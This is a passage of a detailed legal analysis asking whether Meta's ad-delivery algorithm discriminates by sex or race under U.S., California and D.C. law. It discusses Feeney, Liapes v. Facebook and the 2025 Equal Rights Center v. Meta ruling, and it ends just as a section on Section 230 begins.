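Plaintiffs who sue under Section 1981 or Title VI must prove intentional discrimination and cannot rely on disparate impact. California's Unruh Act, which guarantees equal access to business services, also requires intent except in disability cases. Under these laws, proving that Facebook's algorithm skewed an ad's audience is not enough to win without proof of intent.

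### What intent means

A plaintiff can prove intent without showing hostility. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they could prove they were infertile. The company wanted to protect any children the women might have. The Supreme Court held that a kind motive does not make an openly sex-based policy neutral.

If a rule does not mention sex, the plaintiff has to prove that its purpose was discriminatory. The standard definition of discriminatory purpose comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked veterans who passed a civil service exam above everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney, a state employee who was not a veteran, earned the second-highest score on one exam but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Nearly all veterans were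 men, and the Court accepted that legislators knew this. It upheld the law anyway because nothing showed that they had passed it at least partly "because of" its harm to women, and not merely "in spite of" it.

Under *Feeney*, a court first asks whether the rule itself sorts people by sex, openly or covertly. If it does not, the court asks whether the people who adopted it wanted its effect on women. Feeney's claim was constitutional and not under Title VII, but courts often use this definition of intent for statutory claims.

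Whether an ad algorithm's skewed delivery shows intent depends on how the system works and what the company that owns it knows. The system might use sex as an input, or a proxy that someone chose because it correlates with sex. It might instead learn a pattern that correlates with sex without anyone having chosen it. The company might also find out about the skew from an audit and leave it in place.

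### Sex as an input

In the invented auction from earlier, Anna saw a shoe ad worth 6 cents because her estimated 0.2% chance of applying made the trucking ad worth only 4 cents. Suppose engineers change only the sex recorded in Anna's data, and the estimate rises to 0.35%. The trucking ad would then be worth 7 cents and would win, which means Anna missed the job ad because she is a woman.

*City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) is the strongest authority for calling this intentional discrimination. The department made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. That was true, but many women die earlier than the average man. The Supreme Court held that the practice violated Title VII because the law protects individuals and does not let an employer treat them merely as members of a sex. By the same reasoning,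 Facebook could not justify Anna's low score by proving that women generally apply for fewer trucking jobs.

Facebook would answer that it has no separate rate for women and that its model makes an individual prediction for Anna, using sex as one of many signals alongside her own clicks. That answer would be persuasive if changing the sex field almost never changed who saw an ad. But under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer violates Title VII if sex was a motivating factor in an employment practice, even if other factors also contributed. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway limits the remedies but has still violated the law. The other signals would help Facebook more against a race claim under Section 1981, where the plaintiff has to prove that the outcome would have been different if not for race.

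Meta says it has worked to remove such fields from its job-ad models. A plaintiff may therefore find direct use of sex or race only in the delivery of older job ads, or of ads outside Meta's special categories, such as college ads.

### Is predicted engagement a customer preference?

Employers have tried to defend open discrimination by saying that customers want it. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the airline refused to hire men as flight attendants and presented evidence that passengers preferred women. A federal appeals court rejected the defense, reasoning that passengers' preferences could justify excluding men only if the airline could not otherwise do its essential job of transporting people safely.

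Predicted engagement differs from the customer preference in *Diaz* because Facebook withholds an ad from Anna based on what it predicts she wants, not on what other people want. If she has hidden the last three trucking ads she saw, showing her fewer respects her own choice and has nothing to do with her sex. If the prediction comes from what other women clicked, Facebook is attributing a group's tastes to her, which is closer to *Manhart* than to *Diaz*. This is especially likely to happen to new users, because the model has little data to use except the behavior of people who resemble them.

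*Diaz* applies more directly to the businesses that buy ads. A pizza chain could not defend choosing male drivers by saying that its customers like them, and Facebook could not defend choosing men to see the chain's ad by saying that its own customers, the advertisers, want cheap clicks. But neither precedent helps a plaintiff prove that the company based its choice on sex, because Pan American and the Los Angeles department both did so openly. The courts only had to decide whether their reasons excused it.

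### A proxy that someone chose because it tracks sex

A company cannot escape liability by replacing the sex field with a proxy for sex. *Feeney* cites *Guinn v. United States* (1915), in which Oklahoma imposed a literacy test on voters but exempted people whose ancestors could vote on January 1, 1866. The exemption did not mention race, but almost no Black Americans could vote on that date, and the Supreme Court struck it down. If Facebook's engineers replaced the sex field with membership in groups for mothers so that the model could still distinguish women from men, a court would probably find intent.

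Engineers would more plausibly say they chose a signal because it predicts clicks. *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) supports that defense. A company had fired a 62-year-old man shortly before his pension was due to vest. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, because years of service and age are distinct even though they usually rise together. The Court left open whether an employer discriminates by age when it targets workers by pension status because it assumes they are older. Intent therefore depends on why the company chose the signal, and a strong correlation with sex is some evidence of that reason but does not prove it.

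The company's data can provide a better clue. Suppose an audience is half men and half women, and half of it follows a football page. Men make up 80% of the followers and 20% of everyone else. Men click on a trucking ad 1.2% of the time and women 0.4%, whether or not they follow the page. Followers then click 1.04% of the time and non-followers 0.56%. Following the page predicts clicks only because followers are more likely to be men. An interest in diesel engines, by contrast, might predict clicks among men and among women separately, which would give Facebook a neutral reason to use it.

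In *Feeney*, the Court wrote that if a law's unequal impact had no plausible neutral explanation, the impact itself would indicate that the law was sorting by sex. An input that doesn't improve predictions among men or among women comes close to having no neutral explanation. Still, an engineer who never checked for this could have used the football page as an input in good faith.

### A pattern the model learned by itself

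In a modern ad system, perhaps no engineer chose the football page. The model learns from many past clicks, and the pattern that tracks sex may be spread across so many signals that nobody could identify it.

A plaintiff would argue that the company is still responsible, because it built a system to sort people by whatever predicts engagement. Ali and colleagues used nearly transparent pictures to show that Facebook's software makes such predictions before anyone reacts to an ad. The plaintiff would say that if the model in effect identifies which users are women and lowers their scores accordingly, they miss the job ad because of their sex, even if no column in the data is labeled "sex".

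*Feeney* gives Facebook a strong response. Massachusetts legislators knew far more about their law's effect than an engineer knows about a pattern nobody has looked for, and the Court still found no discriminatory purpose. Facebook's designers gave the model one goal, engagement, and the model has no purposes of its own. Facebook could add that most men don't see the trucking ad either, since the Court gave weight to a similar fact in *Feeney*. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, counted about 1.9 million men and 3 million women disadvantaged by the veterans' preference.

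The two sides use "because of" in different senses. The plaintiff means that data carrying information about sex changed the result for a particular woman, while under *Feeney* the phrase refers to people's reasons for adopting a rule. No reported decision appears to settle which sense applies to a learned pattern in ad delivery. On current law, Facebook has the better argument, and disparate impact is the more natural claim. But this reading lets a company delete the sex field, let the model infer sex from other data, and avoid liability for disparate treatment. A court troubled by that result could find covert sorting by sex where a model identifies users' sex almost perfectly and relies on it.

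### Leaving a known skew in place

An audit changes what the company knows about its ad delivery. Meta responded publicly to both the job and college audits. It also has its own measurements for job ads from its Variance Reduction System.

A plaintiff can argue that continuing unchanged after such a warning is a choice. *Feeney* offers some support for this argument, because its definition covers a decision-maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action. In a footnote, the Court added that when a harmful effect is inevitable, a court can draw a strong inference that the decision-maker wanted it. The Justice Department took a similar position in its 2022 housing complaint against Meta.

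The same footnote also helps Meta, because the Court called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". Massachusetts had repeatedly extended its preference while knowing whom it helped. A company that keeps its algorithm because it is profitable is likewise acting in spite of the skew. Meta can also point to the Variance Reduction System as evidence that it tried to narrow some gaps.

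An audit therefore matters most for how the company responds to it. Suppose engineers propose a change that would halve the gap at no cost, and managers reject it. If their emails show that they feared software errors, they acted in spite of the gap, but if the emails show that they liked being able to offer advertisers a mostly male audience, they acted because of it.

Meta might also argue that no employee knew about a particular ad because software handled it. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco rejected a similar argument in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent investment ads. Meta had said that automated tools, not people, reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use those tools (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). Tushnet, a law professor, objects that the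 ruling treats general awareness of fraud as specific knowledge. Even if the ruling is right, it would only partly help a discrimination plaintiff, because *Feeney* requires more than the knowledge required for the fraud claim. Seeborg dismissed the investors' remaining claims in June because federal securities law barred them (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

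### *Liapes v. Facebook*

The most important ruling so far on intent in ad delivery is *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), a California Court of Appeal decision about insurance ads. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user with no life insurance, filed a class action in 2020 under the Unruh Act. She said she had hoped to learn about insurance from ads in her feed but missed several because of her age or sex. One life insurance ad went only to people aged 25 to 45, another only to men aged 30 to 64, and a third only to men aged 30 to 49.

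Liapes challenged both targeting and delivery. Facebook made every advertiser set an age range and gender, although the default was all adults. Its training program suggested that a business with mostly female customers might want to "exclude men". Its Lookalike Audience tool, which found people similar to those on an advertiser's list, used age and gender directly. She alleged that the delivery algorithm also relied heavily on age and gender, even when the advertiser had asked for everyone.

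The trial court dismissed the case. It reasoned that the tools were neutral and had at most an unequal effect, and it held that Section 230 protected Facebook in any event. On September 21, 2023, the appeals court reversed on both points.

The court reasoned that tools that "expressly rely on users' age and gender" are not neutral on their face, so Liapes had alleged intentional discrimination, not disparate impact. Facebook could not shift responsibility to the insurers, because it had built the tools and its algorithm allegedly made distinctions that some insurers never requested. The court accepted that the algorithm might serve a legitimate interest in showing people relevant ads, but held that a business may not pursue that interest by sorting customers by personal characteristics. It quoted an earlier ruling against the dating app Tinder, which had charged older users more, to explain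 that the "quest for profit maximization" can never excuse such discrimination. Under the Unruh Act, predicted engagement is therefore not a sufficient defense if the plaintiff proves that the system used age or sex to make the prediction.

The complaint also quoted Ali and colleagues' finding that Facebook skewed ad delivery by gender despite neutral targeting. The court said that evidence of unequal effects "may be probative of intentional discrimination", but it considered the finding together with the allegation that Facebook expressly used gender and age, and did not suggest that skew alone would have been enough.

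The court also let Liapes claim that Facebook had aided and abetted the insurers' discrimination. Such a claim requires that the defendant knew someone else was discriminating and substantially helped them. Facebook argued that the defendant must also have specifically intended to help, but the court did not decide that question because it found that Liapes had alleged such intent. As with job ads, this theory applies when advertisers excluded women, as the insurers allegedly did, but not when they targeted everyone.

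Section 230 does not protect a company that helps develop unlawful content. The court relied on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), which involved a website that required users to state characteristics such as sex and used the answers to decide which housing listings people saw. Facebook likewise required users to give their age and gender and allegedly built its ad tools around them. The court concluded that Facebook had contributed to the alleged discrimination, not merely published other people's ads. It added that the delivery algorithm made Facebook "more akin to a content developer".

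The court assumed that the complaint was true, as it must at that stage. Nobody had yet proved that the algorithm used age or gender. The court let Liapes make some allegations "upon information and belief" because only Facebook could know the facts.

In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023), Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the ruling, arguing that the court found intent merely because Facebook delivered ads by age or gender, even if it or the advertisers had legitimate business reasons. This is a weak criticism of how the court defined intent, because under *Johnson Controls* a good reason does not make open use of sex unintentional. It is a stronger criticism of how much the Unruh Act forbids, because insurers routinely set prices by age and gender, and almost every business that advertises online could face a similar lawsuit.

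### What happened after the ruling

Industry groups asked the California Supreme Court to intervene. ICLE (2023), a law and economics research center, warned of a "boundless theory of liability", and NetChoice (2023), a technology trade group, argued that the ruling misread the Unruh Act. The court declined to review the case on January 10, 2024, according to Outten & Golden's *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook* (2024). The firm, which represents Liapes, lists no later ruling on its page about the case.

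Other courts have since limited what plaintiffs can do with *Liapes*. In *Shah v. Woodbury University* (2025), a 37-year-old man sued a California university that had allegedly aimed its Facebook ads at women aged 18 to 24. He did not sue Facebook, but accused the university of aiding Facebook's discrimination. Goldman (2025) explains in *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads* that the claim failed because Shah had also alleged that Facebook's algorithm would discriminate whatever audience the university picked. On that account, the university's instructions had not substantially helped Facebook discriminate. An allegation that strengthens a case against the platform can therefore defeat a claim against the advertiser.

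In *Bouck*, the investors alleged that they were targeted with scam ads by race or national origin. Judge Seeborg held that the Unruh Act covers people whom a business excludes, not people who receive unwanted ads. On that reading, a Black user in California who saw too many ads for for-profit colleges would have a stronger claim over the public college ads he was not shown.

A class action against Google over age-targeted ads may provide a further test. In August 2026, Google was asking a different division of the California Court of Appeal to overturn a trial court's order in the case. Washington Legal Foundation supports Google, arguing in *WLF Asks Appeals Court to Vacate Order Treating Ordinary Age-Targeted Ads* (2026) that the order turns rational marketing into a civil rights offense. That division need not follow *Liapes*, so its ruling could create a conflict for the state supreme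 court to resolve. Outside California, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), let a claim of race-based steering of college ads proceed.

### The evidence that could settle intent

Different evidence would matter in each of the four situations.

| Situation | Would support a finding of intent | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
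| Sex is an input | Changing only the sex field changes who sees the ad | Changing the field has no effect |
| Someone chose a proxy | Design documents describe the signal as a way to find men or women | The signal predicts clicks among men and women separately |
| The model learned a pattern | Engineers knew the model had worked out users' sex and chose to rely on it | Engineers tested for such patterns and removed those they found |
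| The company knew of the skew | Managers kept the skew because they wanted the audience it produced | Managers rejected a fix because of its cost or errors |

The platform holds nearly all of this evidence, including the lists of model inputs, the results of internal tests and employees' messages about them. It can also rerun an auction with one feature changed, which no outsider can do. If the model has no sex field to change, engineers can check whether another program could predict users' sex from the numerical summaries the model uses. A positive result would show only that the information is there. To find out whether the model relies on it, they would have to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the gap in delivery closes.

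A plaintiff can prove intent without an admission from the defendant. In *Feeney*, the Court said that proof of intent usually rests on objective factors and cited the list in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). Judges consider the history of a decision, the events that led up to it, any departure from normal procedure and what people said at the time. If Meta ordinarily tested each new signal for skew but skipped the test for one that favored men, a judge could treat that as evidence of intent. Plaintiffs rarely see records of such decisions early in a case, so it is valuable that Liapes was allowed to plead facts she could not yet know.

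A paired-ad audit provides evidence that the platform caused a gap, but not evidence of motive. The audit could find the same ten-point gap in a system that used the sex field and in one that had only learned to favor people who click on trucking ads.

A test that changes the user instead of the ad can come closer to answering the question in *Manhart*, which is whether a person would have been treated differently but for her sex. Datta, Tschantz and Datta did this with simulated Google users, but their experiment could not separate Google's role from the advertiser's. Researchers could separate the two by placing the ad themselves and targeting both sexes equally. On Facebook, they would need matched accounts that differed only in the stated sex, and the company forbids fake accounts. A court could order Meta to run an equivalent test on its own system.

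## The law on education ads and Equal Rights Center v. Meta

Title VII covers jobs, so a plaintiff challenging the delivery of college ads needs a different statute. In their 2024 audit, Imana and colleagues suggest Title VI. They attribute it to a "Civil Rights Act of 1974", but the provision they cite is part of the 1964 Act. More seriously, Title VI covers schools and other bodies that take federal money, and it is not clear that Meta is one of them.

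### Title VI and federal money

Strayer and Colorado State receive federal money through students who pay with federal grants and loans. Meta only sells the schools ads. Congress modeled Title IX, the law on sex discrimination in education, on Title VI. In *NCAA v. Smith* (1999), the Supreme Court held that Title IX did not cover the National Collegiate Athletic Association merely because it collected dues from colleges that received federal money. Similarly, ad fees from Strayer would probably not bring Meta under Title VI.

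A user could sue the college instead, but a college that asked Meta to reach everyone has not selected anyone by race. That would defeat the suit under *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama gave its driver's license exam only in English, and Martha Sandoval argued that this had an unequal effect on people by national origin. The Supreme Court ruled against her 5–4, holding that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination and that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce federal agencies' regulations against unequal effects.

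Federal agencies can no longer fill that gap by enforcing the regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its version in December 2025, but the Education Department's version, which mattered most for colleges, stayed in place at the time, as National Law Review noted. The Education Department's repeal took effect on July 24, 2026, and its Office for Civil Rights now pursues only intentional discrimination, according to *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated* (Mitropoulos and Hildonen, 2026). Mitropoulos and Hildonen expect a court challenge to the repeal, but a successful one would only restore a rule that binds colleges, not Meta.

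### Section 1981 and the missing contract

Section 1981 applies whether or not a school receives federal money. In *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), the Supreme Court applied it to private schools in Virginia that had turned away Black children. One couple had contacted a school after receiving a brochure addressed to "resident" and seeing an ad in the Yellow Pages, and the school refused to deal with them. Skewed delivery differs because a Black user who never sees Colorado State's ad can still apply, and nothing suggests that the college would treat the application differently.

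The user's contract with Meta is a better basis for a Section 1981 claim. Users let Meta collect their data in return for its services, and since 1991 Section 1981 has protected the benefits of an existing contract as well as the chance to make one. But the plaintiff would still have to prove intent and causation. In *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black-owned company alleged that race had played a part in Comcast's refusal to carry its channels. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that it would not have suffered the loss but for its race.

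A user would therefore have to show that Meta would have shown her Colorado State's ad if she had been white. The audit cannot establish this for any one person. Meta could also argue that her own clicks would have led to the same result whatever her race.

Federal law on public accommodations does not help either. Title II of the 1964 Act covers hotels, restaurants, gas stations, theaters and similar places. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a federal trial court held that Title II did not cover AOL's chat rooms because they were not physical places.

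### Two local statutes

The Equal Rights Center avoided these obstacles by suing Meta in the District of Columbia's own trial court under two local laws. One of them, the D.C. Human Rights Act, guarantees everyone the "full and equal enjoyment" of the services of a public accommodation. The Act defines a public accommodation to include anyone who provides a service to a person in the District, even for free and without premises there, so Facebook and Instagram easily qualify.

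Discrimination is also easier to prove under the act than under Section 1981. The act forbids a business to deny equal service "wholly or partially" for a discriminatory reason, so a plaintiff can win even if race was only one of the reasons. Another clause prohibits any practice that has the "effect or consequence" of violating the act, so plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims.

The second law, the D.C. Consumer Protection Procedures Act, lets a nonprofit sue on behalf of consumers over a trade practice that violates any District law. This matters because skewed delivery rarely has an identifiable victim. Neuhtah Opiotennione's federal suit over apartment ads failed for that reason. But the District's courts need not follow the federal rules on standing, and the act sets its own test for nonprofits.

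### What the complaint alleges

The Equal Rights Center first had to explain why missing an ad is a loss, since many people would be glad to see fewer. It argues that personalized ads are part of the service users receive in exchange for their data, because ads tell them about opportunities they would not otherwise have found. According to Brody, if Black users are shown worse opportunities, they get a worse service in exchange for the same data.

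The Center pleads discrimination in two ways. It first alleges that Meta delivers college ads at least partly by race or by proxies for race. As background, the Center describes how Meta once offered advertisers an "ethnic affinity" category for African Americans. Meta renamed the category and withdrew it after lawsuits, but kept another called "African-American Culture". According to the complaint, a 2021 study found that this category reached Black users more accurately than the withdrawn one. Both were targeting tools, so they show that Meta could group users by close proxies for race, but not that its delivery models did so.

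In the second version, the delivery algorithm is a neutral practice with an unequal effect. The Center adds that Meta knew how to respond to such effects. In 2023, Meta wrote that fairness was especially important in housing, employment and credit ads because past unequal treatment still shapes people's economic opportunities. The Center argues that this is equally true of higher education and that Meta has shown no intention of extending its changes to college ads.

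The 2024 audit is the complaint's only direct evidence about the delivery of college ads. The Center summarizes all three experiments, quotes one pair of results from each and correctly explains why the paired design points to Meta's algorithm.

The Center claims more than the audit measured when it says that Black people "were more likely to receive" the for-profit college's ad than the public college's ad. The audit reported the racial makeup of each ad's audience, but the likelihood of receiving an ad also depends on how many people it reached. In one run, Black users made up 54.00% of the audience for Strayer, the for-profit college, and 46.61% of the audience for Colorado State, the public one. If Strayer's ad had reached 1,500 people and Colorado State's had reached 2,000, 810 Black users would have seen Strayer's ad and about 932 would have seen Colorado State's, so Black users would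 have been more likely to see the public college's ad.

The percentages show that Black users fared worse than white users in the delivery of one ad compared with the other, which supports a claim of unequal service. They give weaker support to the Center's statement that Black users "are denied access to information" about public colleges, because nearly half the people who saw Colorado State's ad in that run were Black.

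In a second count, the Center accuses Meta of deceiving users about how it chooses ads. The Center is asking for a jury trial, an order ending the practice, civil penalties and damages, including punitive damages.

### The ruling of July 2025

In April 2025, Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Yvonne Williams refused on July 24 in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Williams quoted a rule that a case may go ahead even if recovery looks "very remote and unlikely". She did not find that Meta had discriminated, and the order does not mention the audit. The order does not bind other judges because it is a trial court ruling.

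Meta argued that the Center lacked standing because it had not identified a consumer or group of consumers who could have sued for themselves, and because the group it did name was too broad. Williams held that Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District were a sufficient class. The District's highest court had already let nonprofits sue on behalf of a store's customers and the general public, so the holding was a routine application of local law.

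**Equal enjoyment of a service.** Williams listed the Center's allegations: the platforms are public accommodations, delivering personalized ads is a service, and Black users do not receive that service equally, at least partly because of their race. She called this an "archetypal allegation" under the Human Rights Act. Brody writes that the court described the claims as archetypal discrimination, but that wording makes her remark sound more like a judgment of Meta's conduct than it was.

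Her brief reasoning on this point did not explain how a court should decide whether two users who see different ads have received unequal service. The question is hard because personalization is meant to show people different ads. A nurse and a plumber who see ads for different tools, for example, are not treated unequally. The Center argues that the difference in this case follows race and concerns opportunities of unequal quality, but it has yet to prove either point.

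Meta argued that the Human Rights Act's separate rule on ads should govern the case. That rule forbids publishing an ad "which indicates" that a business will unlawfully refuse someone equal service. A college ad with neutral text does not indicate this, so the claim would fail under Meta's approach.

Meta's argument has some force, because courts often assume that a specific rule displaces a general one. Williams answered that the advertising rule did not apply, since the Center was complaining about who received the ads, not their content. This is the better reading, because the rule covers messages that announce discrimination, and its existence does not imply that a business may discriminate in another service just because that service involves ads.

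The word "indicating" makes it harder for plaintiffs to win under Title VII's ban on discriminatory job ads. In Equal Rights Center v. Meta, a similar word helped the Center because it kept the narrow rule from displacing the broad one.

Meta also argued that the Center had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination. The order mentions this argument but does not discuss it separately. Brody reads the ruling as upholding both an intent claim and an impact claim. That is a fair description of the result, since Williams dismissed nothing and accepted the allegation that Meta acted partly because of race. But she did not say what would prove intent when a model has learned a pattern from past clicks, so the order gives other courts little guidance on that question.

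For disparate impact, Williams required a specific practice that caused a disparity. She accepted the delivery algorithm as the practice, without requiring the Center to say which part of it produced the skew. She described the disparity as Black users being more likely to see certain ads. Her summary also says that Meta steers ads "based upon" race, an allegation of intent that an impact claim does not require.

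Meta had argued that the Center failed to allege an "unjustified" impact, but Williams did not discuss justification. When the court reaches that issue, Meta will face a stricter test than it would under Title VII. The Human Rights Act excuses a practice with a discriminatory effect only if the business proves it could not operate without that practice. The act expressly rules out justifications based on higher costs, efficiency, comparisons between groups or the preferences of customers.

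That would exclude most of the defenses Meta would be likely to raise. Meta would be comparing groups if it said that Black users click on for-profit college ads more often, and relying on cost if it said that less skewed delivery costs advertisers more. It has also delivered housing ads under its Variance Reduction System since 2023, so it could hardly claim that it cannot do business if it corrects ad delivery. Meta has a better chance of winning by disputing that the disparity exists in the District, or that showing someone an ad for one college instead of another denies them equal service.

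Meta argued that Section 230, a federal law, protects it from liability for ads that colleges wrote. Williams rejected this because the alleged harm came from how Meta steered the ads, not from their content.

### The claim that Meta misled its users

Under the consumer act, a business can be liable for a misleading statement about a material fact even if it did not mean to mislead and nobody was misled. The Center points to Meta's statements that it wants ads to be "as interesting and useful to you as possible" and that its auction maximizes value for people and businesses. The Center says these statements are misleading because Meta delivers college ads partly by race and does not tell users.

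Meta replied that the Center had not identified particular false statements, and that the ones it cited were not misleading as a matter of law. Williams found that the complaint identified several. She also reasoned that it did not matter at this stage whether the statements were misleading as a matter of law, because the Center did not have to show that anyone had been misled. Those are different questions, since a court can ask whether a statement would tend to mislead a reasonable person even if it deceived no one. Williams could have reached the same result by saying that a jury should decide how a reasonable user would understand Meta's promises.

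Meta could plausibly argue to that jury that its promise of "interesting and useful" ads is vague, and that a system that predicts clicks accurately may be keeping it even if the results differ by race. To rebut this, the Center would need evidence that the system relies on race, or on generalizations about racial groups that do not fit the individual user, and the audit cannot provide that evidence. Although the Center does not have to prove intent for its deception claim, it therefore still has to find out how the algorithm works.

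Brody traces the theory to two cases from 1968, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising apartments without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants. The comparison is weaker if Meta's system learned a racial pattern that nobody at the company had identified, because the landlords knew what they were concealing. However, Meta could not claim ignorance of the pattern for the period after the audit appeared.

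### Whether it happened in the District

Meta's best factual objection appears in a footnote to the order. Meta wrote in its motion that there were "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in the District had received the for-profit ads, let alone attended such a college and done worse as a result. Williams answered that this concerned the merits, not standing, so Meta can raise it again.

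The complaint offers little local evidence. Facebook has at least 296,200 users in the District and Instagram at least 492,600. In the 2023–2024 academic year, 3,403 residents applied to colleges through the Common App, a shared online application. About half of the Black students who finished high school in the District in 2021–2022 were in college within six months. These figures show that Black residents use the platforms and go to college, but not which college ads they saw.

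At this early stage, the Center could reasonably ask the court to infer that a national ad system works in Washington as it does where the researchers tested it. That inference is weaker for the contrast between for-profit and public colleges, because the researchers deliberately chose public colleges with few Black students. The District's only public university, the University of the District of Columbia, is historically Black. If Meta's system learned from who attends or engages with a college, it might deliver that university's ads disproportionately to Black users, contrary to the pattern the Center alleges.

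An outside audit in the District would be difficult because its voter records do not list race. Researchers could infer race and combine Black voters from the District with white voters from elsewhere, but errors in those inferences would probably make any racial gap in ad delivery look smaller than it is.

Meta could produce much better evidence by applying the race estimates it developed for housing ads to its records of college ads shown in the District. The Center can demand those records now that the case has survived the motion to dismiss. They would show whether real campaigns reached skewed audiences, but without paired ads the Center would still have to separate Meta's role from the colleges' own targeting.

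### The case since the ruling

Williams ordered Meta to answer the complaint by August 14, 2025, and told both sides to propose a schedule by September 2. *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*, the campaign page of the Center's lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, mentions no later ruling. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the evidence.

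A dispute in other cases could end *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* before a court rules on its claims. In June 2026, Meta asked another Superior Court judge to dismiss a suit by the Consumer Federation of America, a nonprofit, over scam ads on Facebook. Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) relies on the requirement that the consumers a nonprofit represents must be "capable of bringing suit in their own right". Everyone with a Facebook account has agreed to bring disputes with Meta only in California courts. Meta argues that because users cannot sue in the District, a nonprofit cannot sue there for them.

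Superior Court judges have accepted this reasoning in cases that another nonprofit, Travelers United, brought against Hilton, Hyatt and the owner of Avis. In the Hilton case, the judge warned that plaintiffs could otherwise avoid an agreement about where to sue by having an organization file for them.

The District of Columbia (2026) took the opposite position in a March brief in a case about arbitration agreements. It argued that such an agreement does not defeat a claim by a nonprofit that never signed it, and that the law does not require consumers to be able to sue in the same forum as the nonprofit. The District's reading seems better because Meta's terms limit where its users can sue but leave them the right to sue. Meta's reading would also let almost any company with online terms of service keep nonprofits out of the District's courts.

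The D.C. Courts' *February 2026 Regular Calendar* (2026) lists the Hilton and Avis appeals for February 17, 2026, before the D.C. Court of Appeals, the District's highest court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief arguing that federal arbitration law bars nonprofits from suing on behalf of consumers who agreed to arbitrate, according to its *Travelers United, Inc. v. Avis Rent A Car System, LLC* (2025). In June, Meta described both appeals as pending, and the court does not appear to have decided them since.

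Meta did not make this argument in its 2025 motion against the Equal Rights Center, but it may still be able to. The District's courts treat a nonprofit's standing under the consumer act as a question of jurisdiction, which a defendant can ordinarily raise at any time. If Meta won on this ground, Black users in the District would have to sue in California. A court there might apply California's Unruh Act instead of the D.C. Human Rights Act. The claim based on unequal effects would then fail, because the Unruh Act requires intent in race cases.

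### Could plaintiffs bring the same claim elsewhere?

As Mitropoulos and Hildonen point out, the federal repeals leave state civil rights laws in force, but those laws vary widely. The North Carolina and Florida voters in the audit could not have brought this case under their own states' laws. North Carolina has no general law against racial discrimination in public accommodations. Florida has one, but it covers much the same list of hotels, restaurants and theaters as the federal statute.

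California's Unruh Act covers online businesses, and the *Liapes* ruling on insurance ads would help a plaintiff who could allege that Meta's system used race, though the audit alone would not be enough. New York City's human rights law more closely matches the Center's first count because it covers service providers generally and expressly recognizes disparate impact. Washington State resembles the District in another way, because its anti-discrimination statute treats discrimination in trade or commerce as a violation of its consumer protection act.

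Finding someone who can sue would often be harder than finding a law that applies. Many state consumer statutes require a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and a person who was never shown an ad on a free service has not obviously lost either. The District of Columbia is unusual in letting a nonprofit sue on behalf of consumers without naming a specific consumer.

State attorneys general do not have this problem because they have not agreed to Meta's terms of service and can usually demand a company's documents before filing a case. A state could therefore learn whether college ads reached skewed audiences among its own residents before having to allege it. Brody urges attorneys general to use their states' consumer protection laws against discriminatory algorithms.

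Attorneys general could also argue that skewed delivery is unfair, even if Meta deceived nobody. Brody stresses that unfairness is a different test from disparate impact. Under the FTC's version, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A user cannot avoid missing an ad she does not know about. Substantial injury would be harder to prove, because the state would have to link a difference of several percentage points in who saw an ad to the colleges people chose and the debts they took on.

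## Section 230 and the division of responsibility between advertiser and platform

A plaintiff with a sound discrimination claim can still lose if Section 230 protects the platform. Congress exempted some areas of law from this immunity, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, but not civil rights law. In *Chicago Lawyers' Committee v. Craigslist* (2008), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Craigslist from a Fair Housing Act suit over ads with phrases such as "no minorities", because users had written the ads. A job ad that Facebook shows mostly to men differs from the Craigslist ads because its content is legal.

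### The three elements of the immunity

Courts commonly apply a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a Ninth Circuit case. Section 230 protects a defendant if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app;
2. the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information; and
3. someone else provided that information.

Under Section 230, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it, so an advertiser and a platform can both be providers of the same ad. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting the spelling in a discriminatory ad would not be a material contribution.

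Suppose Domino's asks Facebook to show a neutral ad for driver jobs to every adult in Raleigh, and Facebook shows it mostly to men. Facebook provides an interactive computer service, and Domino's wrote the ad. If a woman who missed the ad sued Facebook, the two sides would disagree about whether she was suing it for publishing Domino's words or for something Facebook did itself.

### The platform's argument: choosing an audience is publishing

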